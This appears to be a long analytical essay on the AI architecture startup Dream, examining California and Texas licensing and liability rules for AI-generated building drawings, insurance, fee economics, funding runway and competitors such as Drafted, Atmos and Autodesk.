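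It is harder to say how much the architect has to do before stamping a drawing. California requires responsible control, which it defines as the control that architects ordinarily exercise over the content of their documents "during their preparation".

This wording is awkward for a company that claims to design entire buildings instantly. If Dream's model finishes the accountants' drawings in a minute and the architect first sees them afterwards, then on a strict reading nobody with a licence controlled their preparation. The California board treats stamping such documents as aiding and abetting unlicensed practice. It lets an architect take over another architect's plans after reviewing them completely and making any necessary changes, but both must hold California licences, which an AI model can't do.

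On a more generous reading, the model is a fast drafter. Unlicensed people have long drawn plans for architects to stamp, and California permits this for any building as long as an architect has responsible control. If the architect sets the limits, rejects the first two layouts and moves the stairs in the third, the plans are still being prepared until the architect stops making changes. This view seems more sensible, because an architect who has revised a generated plan for three days may know it better than one who glanced at a junior colleague's work. But it depends on the architect doing the revising, and a company that sells speed has a reason to keep the revision short.

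Texas has a rule for a similar situation, in which a local architect seals the drawings for a prototype, a standard building that somebody else designed, such as a chain restaurant, at a new site. *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 1.105* allows this only if the architect thoroughly reviews "all aspects" of the design, adapts it to the site and ensures that it complies with the law. A building that a model generates for one plot isn't really a prototype, and neither the Texas rule nor the California definition mentions AI. But the rule suggests how much review a board might expect from an architect who starts with a finished draft.

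Under Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, an engineer who signs a design must be able to answer questions from a competent engineer in the same field, in enough detail to leave little doubt about the signer's technical knowledge of the work. If asked why a beam is 160 millimetres deep, the signer would need to know the span, the load and where both numbers came from, because saying that the AI model chose the depth would hardly show that knowledge.

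*22 Tex. Admin. Code § 1.104* requires a Texas architect who modifies a document carrying another architect's seal to take reasonable steps to notify that architect beforehand and to mark the changes clearly. Marking the changes is easy if the software moved one wall, but if it regenerated the whole floor and shifted the stair core by 10 centimetres, the second architect first has to find every difference.

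### Which buildings need a licensed designer

Many houses don't legally need an architect. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 5537*, anyone in California may design a timber-framed house of up to two storeys and a basement, or a similar building with up to four homes. If part of the house departs from conventional framing, an architect or engineer has to design that part. FindLaw's *Activities of Certain Persons Not Represented to Be Architects* lists broader exemptions in Texas, covering one- and two-family houses of any size, apartment buildings of up to two storeys and 16 homes, and small commercial buildings.

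Texas has separate exemptions for engineering. Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *When is a Professional Engineer required on a project?* lists private dwellings separately from other buildings, for which the limits include 5,000 square feet and a span of 24 feet. The state rules produce different answers for the same building:

| Private building | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
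| Two-storey timber-framed house, conventional framing | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| The accountants' two-storey office, 6,000 sq ft | An architect, or a civil or structural engineer | Engineers, but probably no architect |
| Three-storey office, 50,000 sq ft | An architect, or a civil or structural engineer | An architect and engineers |

The Texas Board of Architectural Examiners' *When to Engage an Architect or Approved Engineer* (2024) defines a commercial building as one used mainly for buying, selling or exchanging goods or services. An accountancy practice sells services, so its office probably qualifies, and it is within the limits of two storeys and 20,000 square feet.

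In California, an architect may also seal the structural, mechanical, electrical and plumbing drawings of any building, except the structural drawings of a hospital. Dream's architect could therefore legally seal these drawings for the accountants' office without a separate engineer. This would usually be unwise on a building of any complexity, and architects normally hire engineers for the parts they don't know well. In Texas, engineers would have to design the office's structure and services, and *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 1.142* forbids architects from sealing documents on subjects in which they aren't qualified.

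Some of Dream's commercial work may not need a licence either. Its first market includes shop fronts, and unlicensed people in California can design a shop front or an interior alteration if it doesn't affect the building's structure, earthquake resistance or safety. They aren't allowed to design the ducts, wiring or pipes.

#### What the Austin home shows

The Austin home is good evidence that Dream can take a project all the way to a house someone can live in. Many design startups never get that far, and a builder had to be able to work from the drawings. But Texas state law doesn't require an architect or engineer for a private house, though the city or the builder could have asked for one. Completing the home therefore doesn't show that Dream can meet the state's requirement for a professional to check the design of an office.

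The house also had few of the coordination and fire-exit problems that make offices and data centres harder to design. Dream could provide more evidence from the project by publishing the drawings, the number of questions the builder asked, and the final cost alongside the first estimate.

A Texas company may design an exempt building without a licence, but it must not use the word "architect" when it offers to do so. A news article described Dream as the architect of record for the house in Austin. If that description is accurate, Dream should have had a registered architect and a registered firm, even though the house required neither.

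### An undersized beam, two years later

The 160-millimetre beam can show who would pay for an AI model's mistake. The model sized it for a 4-metre span, but the real gap was 5 metres. Suppose the beam supports the upper floor of the accountants' office. Two years after moving in, the staff line up filing cabinets above it, and a crack opens in the ceiling below. An engineer measures the span and finds the error. Strengthening the beam, rebuilding the ceiling and renting desks elsewhere for a month costs a total of $130,000.

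**The owner** pays first and then tries to recover the money. Texas and California generally allow claims about hidden faults in a commercial building for up to ten years after completion, though a shorter deadline usually starts when the owner finds the fault. If the right beam would have cost $600 more in the first place, the owner can expect to recover at most $129,400 of the $130,000, because they would have paid the other $600 anyway.

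**The contractor** has a good defence if it installed the beam shown on the drawing. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who follows the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in them. Texas courts long gave contractors less protection, but a 2021 statute now gives them similar protection on most commercial projects, provided that they report faults they discover or should reasonably have noticed. A steel worker would see a 5-metre beam on the drawing and a 5-metre gap on site, and would have no reason to check the engineer's separately filed calculation, which used 4 metres. The contractor would be liable if the drawing had called for a stronger beam and it had installed this one to save money.

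**The architect and the engineer** are the most likely to have to pay damages. Texas holds architects to the care that "reasonably prudent architects" would use in similar circumstances, and courts judge engineers in much the same way, so the owner has to show that somebody was careless, not just that the building has a flaw. The model's mistake neither proves carelessness nor excuses it. The dispute would be over whether a careful engineer would have compared the span in the calculation with the span on the plan. Most engineers would probably say yes, since the check takes a minute or two.

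The contracts determine whom the owner pursues first. If Dream was the architect of record and hired the engineer as its consultant, the owner can claim against Dream for the engineer's mistake, and Dream can try to recover the money from the engineer. If the owner hired the engineer directly, the owner would claim against the engineer, who might blame Dream if the 4 metres came from its floor plan. In California, Dream's architect might have sealed the structural sheet alone, in which case no engineer would share the cost of the claim.

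**The insurer** then pays most of what Dream or the engineer owes, if the policy covers it. With a $25,000 deductible, Dream would pay $25,000 of the $129,400 and its insurer $104,400. Policies for architects and engineers usually cover careless mistakes but not guarantees. If Dream promised error-free drawings in a sales contract, it could therefore be liable for a mistake its insurer won't pay for.

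Most of these policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, however old the design is. If someone discovers the problem with the beam in year six and Dream stopped buying insurance in year four, the owner may have nobody to collect from. The risk is greater with a startup than with an established firm, so a client could ask Dream to buy cover for claims made after the policy ends.

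Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers accidents such as a visitor's fall, but an architect's design errors normally come under professional liability. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion in 2025 that extended to professional errors. Such an exclusion would make a policy almost worthless for a company whose every drawing starts with an AI model, so clients have good reason to ask for the policy wording as well as the insurance certificate.

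**The software supplier** usually avoids most of the liability, because software licences tend to disclaim responsibility for the output and limit any payment to roughly what the customer paid in fees. If an independent architect had used Dream's platform on a $12,000 annual licence with such a limit, the architect could be liable for the whole $129,400 and recover at most $12,000 from Dream. (The limit wouldn't bind a passer-by injured by the ceiling, who never signed the licence.) If Dream was the architect of record, it would have no separate software supplier to recover anything from. The difference between the two accounts of Dream's ten projects is therefore worth well over $100,000 for this one beam.

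### Taking responsibility or selling software

Acting as architect of record gives Dream a strong reason to find its own mistakes. A company that only licensed the software could leave its customers to catch errors, such as a short beam, and to pay for any they missed. Dream's role also makes buying easier for a developer, who gets drawings ready for a permit application and one firm to call when something is wrong. Dream's architects also see the examiners' comments and the contractor's questions, which the company could use to improve its models.

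The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because insurance would cover much of the cost of a fault, and the fault may take years to appear, while a startup with $17 million has to think about its next funding round well before then. The individual architect may have more to lose than the company, since the California board can discipline architects who stamp drawings they didn't control. Much would depend on whether that architect can delay a project without asking the founders first.

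Human review also limits how fast Dream can work. If the accountants' permit set has 40 sheets and a careful review takes half an hour per sheet, the architect needs 20 hours, however quickly the model drew the sheets. At that rate, 1,000 projects a year would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 architects doing nothing else, plus the engineers' time. That is a small staff for 1,000 buildings, so review would not stop Dream from growing, but Dream could not deliver sealed drawings instantly. If a board wanted the architect involved throughout the preparation, the hours would rise.

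Other startups have made similar choices. Tan wrote that at Pantheon, an AI architecture company also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an architect verifies everything the software generates before a customer sees it. Spacial, which designs homes with AI, employs state-licensed engineers. Cedar, a housing design firm with both architects and software engineers, has its designers work on projects up to the construction documents. Its job advertisement for an "Architectural Designer / Architect" reserves the title "Architect" for applicants with a Texas licence.

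Atmos, a startup that designed custom homes with its own staff of designers, gradually became much like an ordinary architecture firm and then closed, according to *This founder just landed funding for a second go*. Its software may have been too weak, since it predated the current generation of AI models. Dream could show that its software saves more work than Atmos's did by publishing how many hours its architects and engineers spent on each of the ten projects, and whether the later ones took less time than the first.

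## How Dream could make money, and who it competes with

Dream appears to run two businesses. It sells developers and AEC professionals a tool for sketching buildings and estimating their cost. It also works as a design firm, and presumably earns fees when it acts as architect of record. Sunil reports that Dream has begun selling the tool, and Dina describes the design work. Neither gives a price, and Dream has not published its revenue.

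### A licence or a fee

Many architects charge a percentage of the construction cost. The AIA, the main professional body for US architects, gives typical rates of 8–15% for new buildings and 15–20% for remodels. At 8%, the fee for the accountants' $2.4 million office is $192,000, which often has to pay for the engineers too. Suppose the engineers take 40%, or $76,800. An ordinary architecture firm might then spend $90,000 on 900 hours of work at $100 an hour, and $5,760, or 3% of the fee, on insurance. That leaves about $19,000, a margin of 10%.

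If Dream's software cut the 900 hours to 200, the same project would leave about $89,000, or 47%. As the design firm, Dream would keep all of the $70,000 saved on labour. If Dream instead licensed the software to an independent architect, the architect would save $70,000 on every such project and pay Dream an assumed $12,000 a year.

Other startups also sell finished work instead of software. Dina (2026), in *Build raises $8.5M to automate data-centre due diligence*, describes Build, which uses AI for the checks a buyer makes on a site before committing to it. Build sells these checks as a service and says its AI cuts the work by 95%.

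| | Selling the tool | Working as the design firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $12,000 a year per customer (assumed) | $192,000 for the accountants' office |
| Main costs | Computing and customer support | Engineers, architects' hours, insurance |
| Margin before overheads | Perhaps 75% | 10% at 900 hours, 47% at 200 hours |
| Liability for a faulty beam | Usually limited to the licence fees | The full damages, less insurance |
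| Next sale | The customer renews | The client needs another building |
| Growth | Few extra staff | About 11 more architects per 100 offices, at 200 hours each |

The two businesses also conflict. An architecture firm that buys the tool competes with Dream for the same developers. One of those developers could take the firm's early sketches to Dream and ask for the permit drawings at a lower fee. The firm might also worry that Dream would train its models on the firm's project files. Dream could promise in the contract not to take such work or train on the files, but a cautious firm might still prefer a supplier that isn't an architect.

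Developers have less to worry about, because they pay design fees instead of earning them. If Dream offered them a cheap tool for concepts and cost estimates, a developer who came up with a promising scheme in it could order the permit set from Dream's design service too. The tool's main value would then be the design work it brings in, and Dream could charge almost nothing for the tool itself.

### What a lower fee would save

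An 8% fee on the $20 million of development that Dream says it has supported would be $1.6 million in total, not per year. If engineers took 40% of that, Dream would have kept $960,000. Its actual income is probably lower, since it may not have been the designer on all of that work.

Dream could also use its savings to charge less than other architects. If it halved the 8% fee, the client would save 4% of the construction cost, or $96,000 on the accountants' office. The saving is worthwhile, but two contractors' bids for the same building can easily differ by more than that.

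Dream would lose money if it halved the fee while the engineers still charged $76,800, because the remaining $19,200 would not cover the $20,000 cost of the architect's 200 hours. But if the software prepared most of the structural and MEP drawings, and the engineers charged $30,000 to direct and correct that work, Dream would keep about $43,000 after paying its architect and insurer. This may be the best commercial reason for Dream to model beams and ducts, since a company that automated only the architect's drawings could not afford to halve the price of a full design.

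### Rework and time

Clients could save more if better drawings prevented rework, which means doing part of a job again, such as taking down a new ceiling because a duct doesn't fit above it. Peter Love, an Australian construction researcher, found in a 2002 survey of 161 building projects that the direct cost of rework averaged 6.4% of the contract value. For the accountants' office, that would be $153,600. Much rework comes from poor workmanship or clients who change their minds. If design problems caused half of the rework cost, and Dream prevented half of that, the client would save $38,400, or 1.6% of the construction cost.

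An older study by James Burati and colleagues suggests a larger opportunity. On nine US industrial projects, design changes, errors and omissions accounted for an average of 9.5% of total project cost. But that figure includes improvements and changes that clients asked for, and software can't prevent clients from asking for changes.

Finishing sooner may be worth more than either saving, depending on the building. If the office is worth $20,000 a month to its developer in rent and avoided interest, finishing three months early is worth $60,000. A 2-megawatt data centre that costs $20 million might bring in $180 a month per kilowatt, or $360,000 a month, so finishing it three months early would be worth over $1 million.

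| Possible saving for the client | Accountants' office | 2-megawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Halving an 8% design fee | $96,000 | $800,000 |
| Preventing a quarter of rework | $38,400 | $320,000 |
| Opening three months earlier | $60,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Total, as a share of construction cost | 8.1% | 11% |

The estimated fee saving for the data centre is on the high side, because designers usually charge a lower percentage when much of the budget goes on equipment. The time saving depends on what is holding up the project. If the power company needs two years to connect the site, getting permit drawings three months early won't make the data centre open any sooner. But early drawings would help a developer whose site already has power, which makes data centres an attractive market for Dream even though they are much harder to design than the houses it started with.

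### Has the ability to build declined?

In Sunil's account of the interview, Mathur told TechCrunch that "our ability to build the physical world around us has actually decreased". US productivity figures mostly support this. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the whole economy roughly doubled.

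Part of that decline could be a measurement error. Statisticians comparing a house built in 1970 with one built in 2020 have to work out how much of the difference in price reflects better quality. If they attribute too much of it to inflation, real output looks too low. Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used price indexes designed for particular kinds of building, and found rising productivity in the construction of houses, apartments and industrial buildings. Goolsbee and Syverson tried to avoid the problem by counting homes built per worker, and found no sign of the growth seen in other industries. Construction productivity has therefore improved slowly at best, and may well have declined.

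Mathur's explanation is weaker than the claim itself. Architects were switching from drawing boards to CAD in the 1980s, and many later switched to BIM, yet builders didn't become much more productive. The tools may have been as bad as Mathur says, or drawing may never have been the main constraint. Edward Glaeser and other economists partly blame land-use rules, which they argue keep projects small and so prevent builders from growing large enough to become efficient. Dream's models could help a developer find a design that fits the zoning, but they can't change how many homes a city allows.

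Labour is another constraint, because Dream can give an electrician a clearer drawing but someone still has to install the wiring. In a survey by two US construction organisations, 88% of firms with openings for craft workers said the jobs were at least as hard to fill as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *The House AI Can Draw Is Not the Life It Is Meant to Hold* (2026).

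a16z, Dream's main investor, made a similar argument when it backed the homebuilding startup Mosaic, writing that factory methods had delivered "only minimal cost improvements" for homes. That counts against the idea that one better technique will make building cheap, though a16z concluded, more hopefully, that the industry needed better software.

### What $17 million buys

Dream advertised for an engineer in August 2025 at a salary of $160,000 to $220,000. An employee paid the midpoint of $190,000 would cost $270,000 a year, assuming another 25% for payroll taxes and benefits and $32,500 for the office, equipment and recruiting. A staff of 20 at that rate would cost $5.4 million a year, so $17 million would last a little over three years.

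That leaves out computing. Running 64 AI processors continuously, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, costs $1.4 million a year. This raises annual spending to $6.8 million, so the $17 million lasts two and a half years. If the $17 million includes the $3.5 million that Dream already had in August 2025, the remaining $13.5 million lasts two years. Startups usually begin raising their next round well before they run out of money, so Dream probably has to show convincing results during 2028, or earlier if it hires quickly.

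Income would extend that period. Each office like the accountants' leaves Dream about $109,000, after engineers and insurance, to pay its staff, including the architects. Dream would need 62 such offices a year to cover $6.8 million. They would cost about $150 million to build, more than seven times all the development Dream says it has supported so far. If Dream sold only the tool, it would need about 570 customers paying $12,000 a year, and more to cover customer support as well.

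### A large seed round, but not an unusual one

The median US seed round in 2025 was around $4 million, according to Carta, which keeps shareholder records for startups. Dream's was about four times as large, but several companies in its field have raised similar sums, perhaps because training models and hiring professionals are both expensive.

Kahn reported a $20 million seed round in December 2025 for Endra, the Swedish startup that automates MEP design. Drafted, a San Francisco company that generates house designs, raised a $16 million seed round, according to *Drafted Secures $16M in Funding to Reshape Home Design With AI* (2026). Illoca's seed round was $13 million. Archiboost AI raised $6.2 million across two rounds, according to Russo's *Archiboost AI Raises Combined $6.2M Pre-Seed and Seed Round* (2026). Its software reviews designs for code violations and other technical risks,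 which is a smaller task than designing a whole building.

Two older companies have raised more. Pantheon, the AI architecture firm in which Tan announced a stake in 2024, raised $25 million in a round that Andreessen Horowitz also led. Higharc, which makes design software for housebuilders, has raised about $95 million over several rounds. Housebuilders sell the same plans many times with small changes, so one customer can use the software for hundreds of homes. Dream's designs for offices and data centres will be reused less often.

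### Is Dream's approach unique?

Tan's explanation for backing Dream was "I have not seen anybody take the technical approach", meaning that the company does everything with its own models. Read literally, this is hard to accept, because several competitors train their own models too:

- Y Combinator's *Drafted*, a profile by the startup accelerator that invested in the company, says Drafted is building generative models for floor plans and elevations. Users can fix the outline of the house and the positions of rooms, and those limits persist through later versions.
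- Davis AI is training discrete-diffusion models for building layouts.
- Autodesk announced its own "neural CAD" models in September 2025, including one that turns a rough building shape into more detailed layouts.

Tan may have meant something narrower. Drafted's product focuses on the layout and appearance of houses, and Endra specialises in MEP. Dream describes a single set of models that designs the rooms, structure and services of a commercial building, which would be unusual. Tan has probably seen more of the field than most people, but the remark is about how the company works rather than the quality of its designs.

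To justify the cost of training them, Dream's models have to be noticeably better than general-purpose models at some expensive task, such as fitting ducts around beams. Customers don't benefit just because Dream trained the models itself. If a competitor could produce the same permit set using a general-purpose model with a good BIM tool and rule checker, Dream would have spent millions on training while the competitor paid only for use.

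### New drawing tools

Sunil names Motif, Snaptrude and Arcol as other startups trying to modernise the industry's software. All three let architects model buildings together online, and they compete with Dream's tool more than with its design service.

Motif is the best-funded of them, having announced $46 million in funding in January 2025. One of its co-founders, Amar Hanspal, is a former co-chief executive of Autodesk. Its first product let teams review and present designs from existing programs, so a firm could try it without giving up Revit. Snaptrude and Arcol both run in a web browser. Snaptrude can pass its models to Revit for the later stages, and Arcol updates floor areas and other figures as the architect changes a building's shape. All three were available to customers by the end of 2025.

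Paris-based Rayon serves interior designers, a neighbouring market. It raised €10 million in September 2026 to add 3D and AI to its browser-based drawing software (Constantin, 2026, *Rayon raises €10M to bring AI and 3D to its interior design software*), whereas Dream started with AI and has to make its output editable. Rayon's approach is safer, because people can keep drawing by hand when the AI is wrong. Dream's could save more labour if the models become reliable enough that an architect rarely needs to redraw anything.

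These companies also have an advantage in selling to architects, since none of them is known for taking on design commissions itself. But their tools leave the architect with most of the drawing and all of the responsibility, so a developer who wants a permit set would still have to hire someone to use them.

### Engineering firms and data centres

Spacial, the home-design startup with licensed engineers, competes more with Dream's design business. Engineering a house is a narrower job than acting as architect of record, but it is easier to repeat, because an architect can send Spacial one house after another without changing how the rest of the project is run. Endra is a closer rival for commercial buildings, since Dream itself uses routing ducts and pipes as its example. If either company becomes very good at its specialty, an ordinary architecture firm could combine the two kinds of service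 and offer much of what Dream promises.

ArchiLabs has moved in the same direction as Dream. According to Y Combinator's *ArchiLabs*, it began with a chat assistant that wrote and ran small programs to automate tedious work in Revit and similar tools. One of its founders had run a homebuilding business in Texas and written a CAD program from scratch. The company has since focused on data-centre design. Build serves the same developers earlier, while they are still choosing a site.

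Data centres attract all these companies because the buildings are expensive, the owners are in a hurry, and racks and cooling units repeat in regular rows. But the largest owners have their own design standards and long-standing engineers. They are unlikely to trust a new supplier with a whole site until it has finished smaller ones, and Dream's only reported finished project is a house.

### Autodesk

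Dream wants to replace Autodesk's programs, which is hard even with a better product. Engineers, contractors and clients exchange Revit files, and an architecture firm may have thousands of doors, windows and standard details saved in that format. If the accountants' architect changed software, the mechanical engineer would still expect a Revit model. Dream's design business avoids much of this problem, because a developer who buys finished drawings doesn't need to learn the program used to make them.

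Autodesk can also spend far more than Dream. Its research and development budget is about $1.5 billion a year, so Dream's seed round would cover about four days of it. In February 2026, Autodesk invested $200 million in World Labs, nearly 12 times what Dream raised. World Labs is best known for scenes that people can explore, and its models don't size beams, so the investment hasn't given Autodesk a direct equivalent of what Dream describes. It does give Autodesk early access to a leading research team while Autodesk develops its own building models.

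Autodesk's business model gives Dream an opening. Autodesk sells Revit mainly by subscription, at roughly $3,000 a year per user in the United States. If AI let three drafters do the work of ten, Autodesk could lose about $21,000 a year from that firm unless it raised its prices or charged for the AI. Dream has no subscriptions to protect. But the opening may not last long, because Autodesk can change how it charges more easily than Dream can persuade the industry to switch file formats.

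### Atmos and the cost of unfinished designs

Atmos is a useful precedent because it sold a similar combination of software and professional design, though only for houses. Nick Donahue and two co-founders started it around 2019. According to Atmos's 2022 announcement of a $12.5 million round, a customer chose a plot, designed a house within a budget and approved it in 3D, and then a builder that Atmos had vetted took over. Jome's *Atmos*, a company profile, adds that an in-house architecture team worked with the customers, and that Atmos also managed the surveys and engineering.

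Atmos was officially based in San Francisco, but most of its staff worked in North Carolina, where it was licensed and served the areas around Raleigh and Charlotte, WRAL TechWire reported. It charged 6% of the cost of building the house, according to *Atmos*, an entry in a Spanish government database of startups. The entry estimates the company's revenue at $2.5 million in 2021, $3.9 million in 2022 and $4.1 million in 2023. If those estimates are right and all the revenue came from 6% fees, customers' houses accounted for about $68 million of construction in 2023, more than three times Dream's total so far. Atmos had enough demand for its designs, but its estimated revenue growth fell from 56% in 2022 to 5% in 2023.

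Donahue shut Atmos down in early 2025, after raising about $20 million. According to the article on Drafted's funding, he closed it because high interest rates made it harder for customers to afford houses they had spent months designing. On a 30-year loan of $500,000, the monthly payment is about $2,110 at 3% interest and $3,330 at 7%. If rates rose during the design process, a family might no longer be able to borrow enough to build the house. Y Combinator's *Atmos* now lists the company as inactive.

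In 2022 Atmos had presented the same conditions as an opportunity. Donahue told WRAL TechWire that with mortgage rates around 7%, buyers had to be pickier, which should have favoured a house designed to suit them. The company also argued that builders with fewer sales would welcome customers who brought their own financing. Both arguments were reasonable, but they depended on customers still being able to get loans.

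Some companies in the business survived high interest rates. Garfinkle (2025), in *This Thrive-backed startup says it aspires to be the "Amazon of homes"*, found Homebound selling million-dollar homes online in Denver, Dallas and Houston. Atmos was probably more exposed because its staff did so much work before a customer was certain to build. Suppose Atmos charges a 6% fee on a $700,000 house, or $42,000, mostly due once construction starts, and each design takes $20,000 of staff time. If one customer in three goes ahead, Atmos spends $60,000 on designs to earn $42,000. If software reduced the staff time to $5,000 per design, Atmos would spend $15,000 and have $27,000 left at the same cancellation rate.

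This part of the Atmos case applies most directly to Dream, whose fees also depend on somebody deciding to build. Developers cancel offices when interest rates rise or tenants disappear. With fast models, Dream would lose little money on a cancelled concept, but it would lose much more on a permit set that architects and engineers had already reviewed. Atmos also had to find land and builders for its customers, while a commercial developer normally arrives with a site and hires a contractor separately. The largest data centre owners can also pay for their buildings without a mortgage, though a fall in spending on AI would hurt that market badly.

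### Drafted, without the design firm

Donahue's next company, Drafted, gives customers a design tool without a full architectural service. In a comment on the launch site Product Hunt, reproduced in hunted.space's *Drafted*, Donahue explained that homeowners, architects and builders at the earlier business all kept asking what they could design within given limits. Answering often took a lot of design work before anyone knew whether the idea was worth pursuing. Drafted produces floor plans, elevations and a 3D model in seconds, and users can export CAD and PDF files for the professionals who take over.

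According to Y Combinator, Drafted has nine employees, has raised $17.5 million in total, and attracted 120,000 people in a month, who generated 325,000 designs. Most of the growth came from social media, and many visitors may only have been playing with the tool. In May 2026 Donahue expected to start charging about $1,000 for a basic set of plans within three to six months. If each employee costs $270,000 a year, Drafted would need about 200 sales a month to pay its staff, or one for every 600 visitors at that rate of traffic. It could reach that number even if most visitors never built anything.

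Drafted may not stay this simple. On its recruiting page, the company says it will begin with single-family homes and expand into every part of the work before construction (Drafted, 2026). The further it expands, the more it will need engineers, permits and someone to take responsibility, as Atmos did.

Dream is already doing that more expensive work, with about as much money as Drafted. It can limit the risk by charging for each stage as it finishes, so that a developer pays for the concept before Dream's architect starts on the permit set. Commercial clients are used to paying in stages. For the accountants' office, a first payment of 15% of the $192,000 fee would be $28,800, enough to pay for all 200 of the architect's hours even if the project stopped there.
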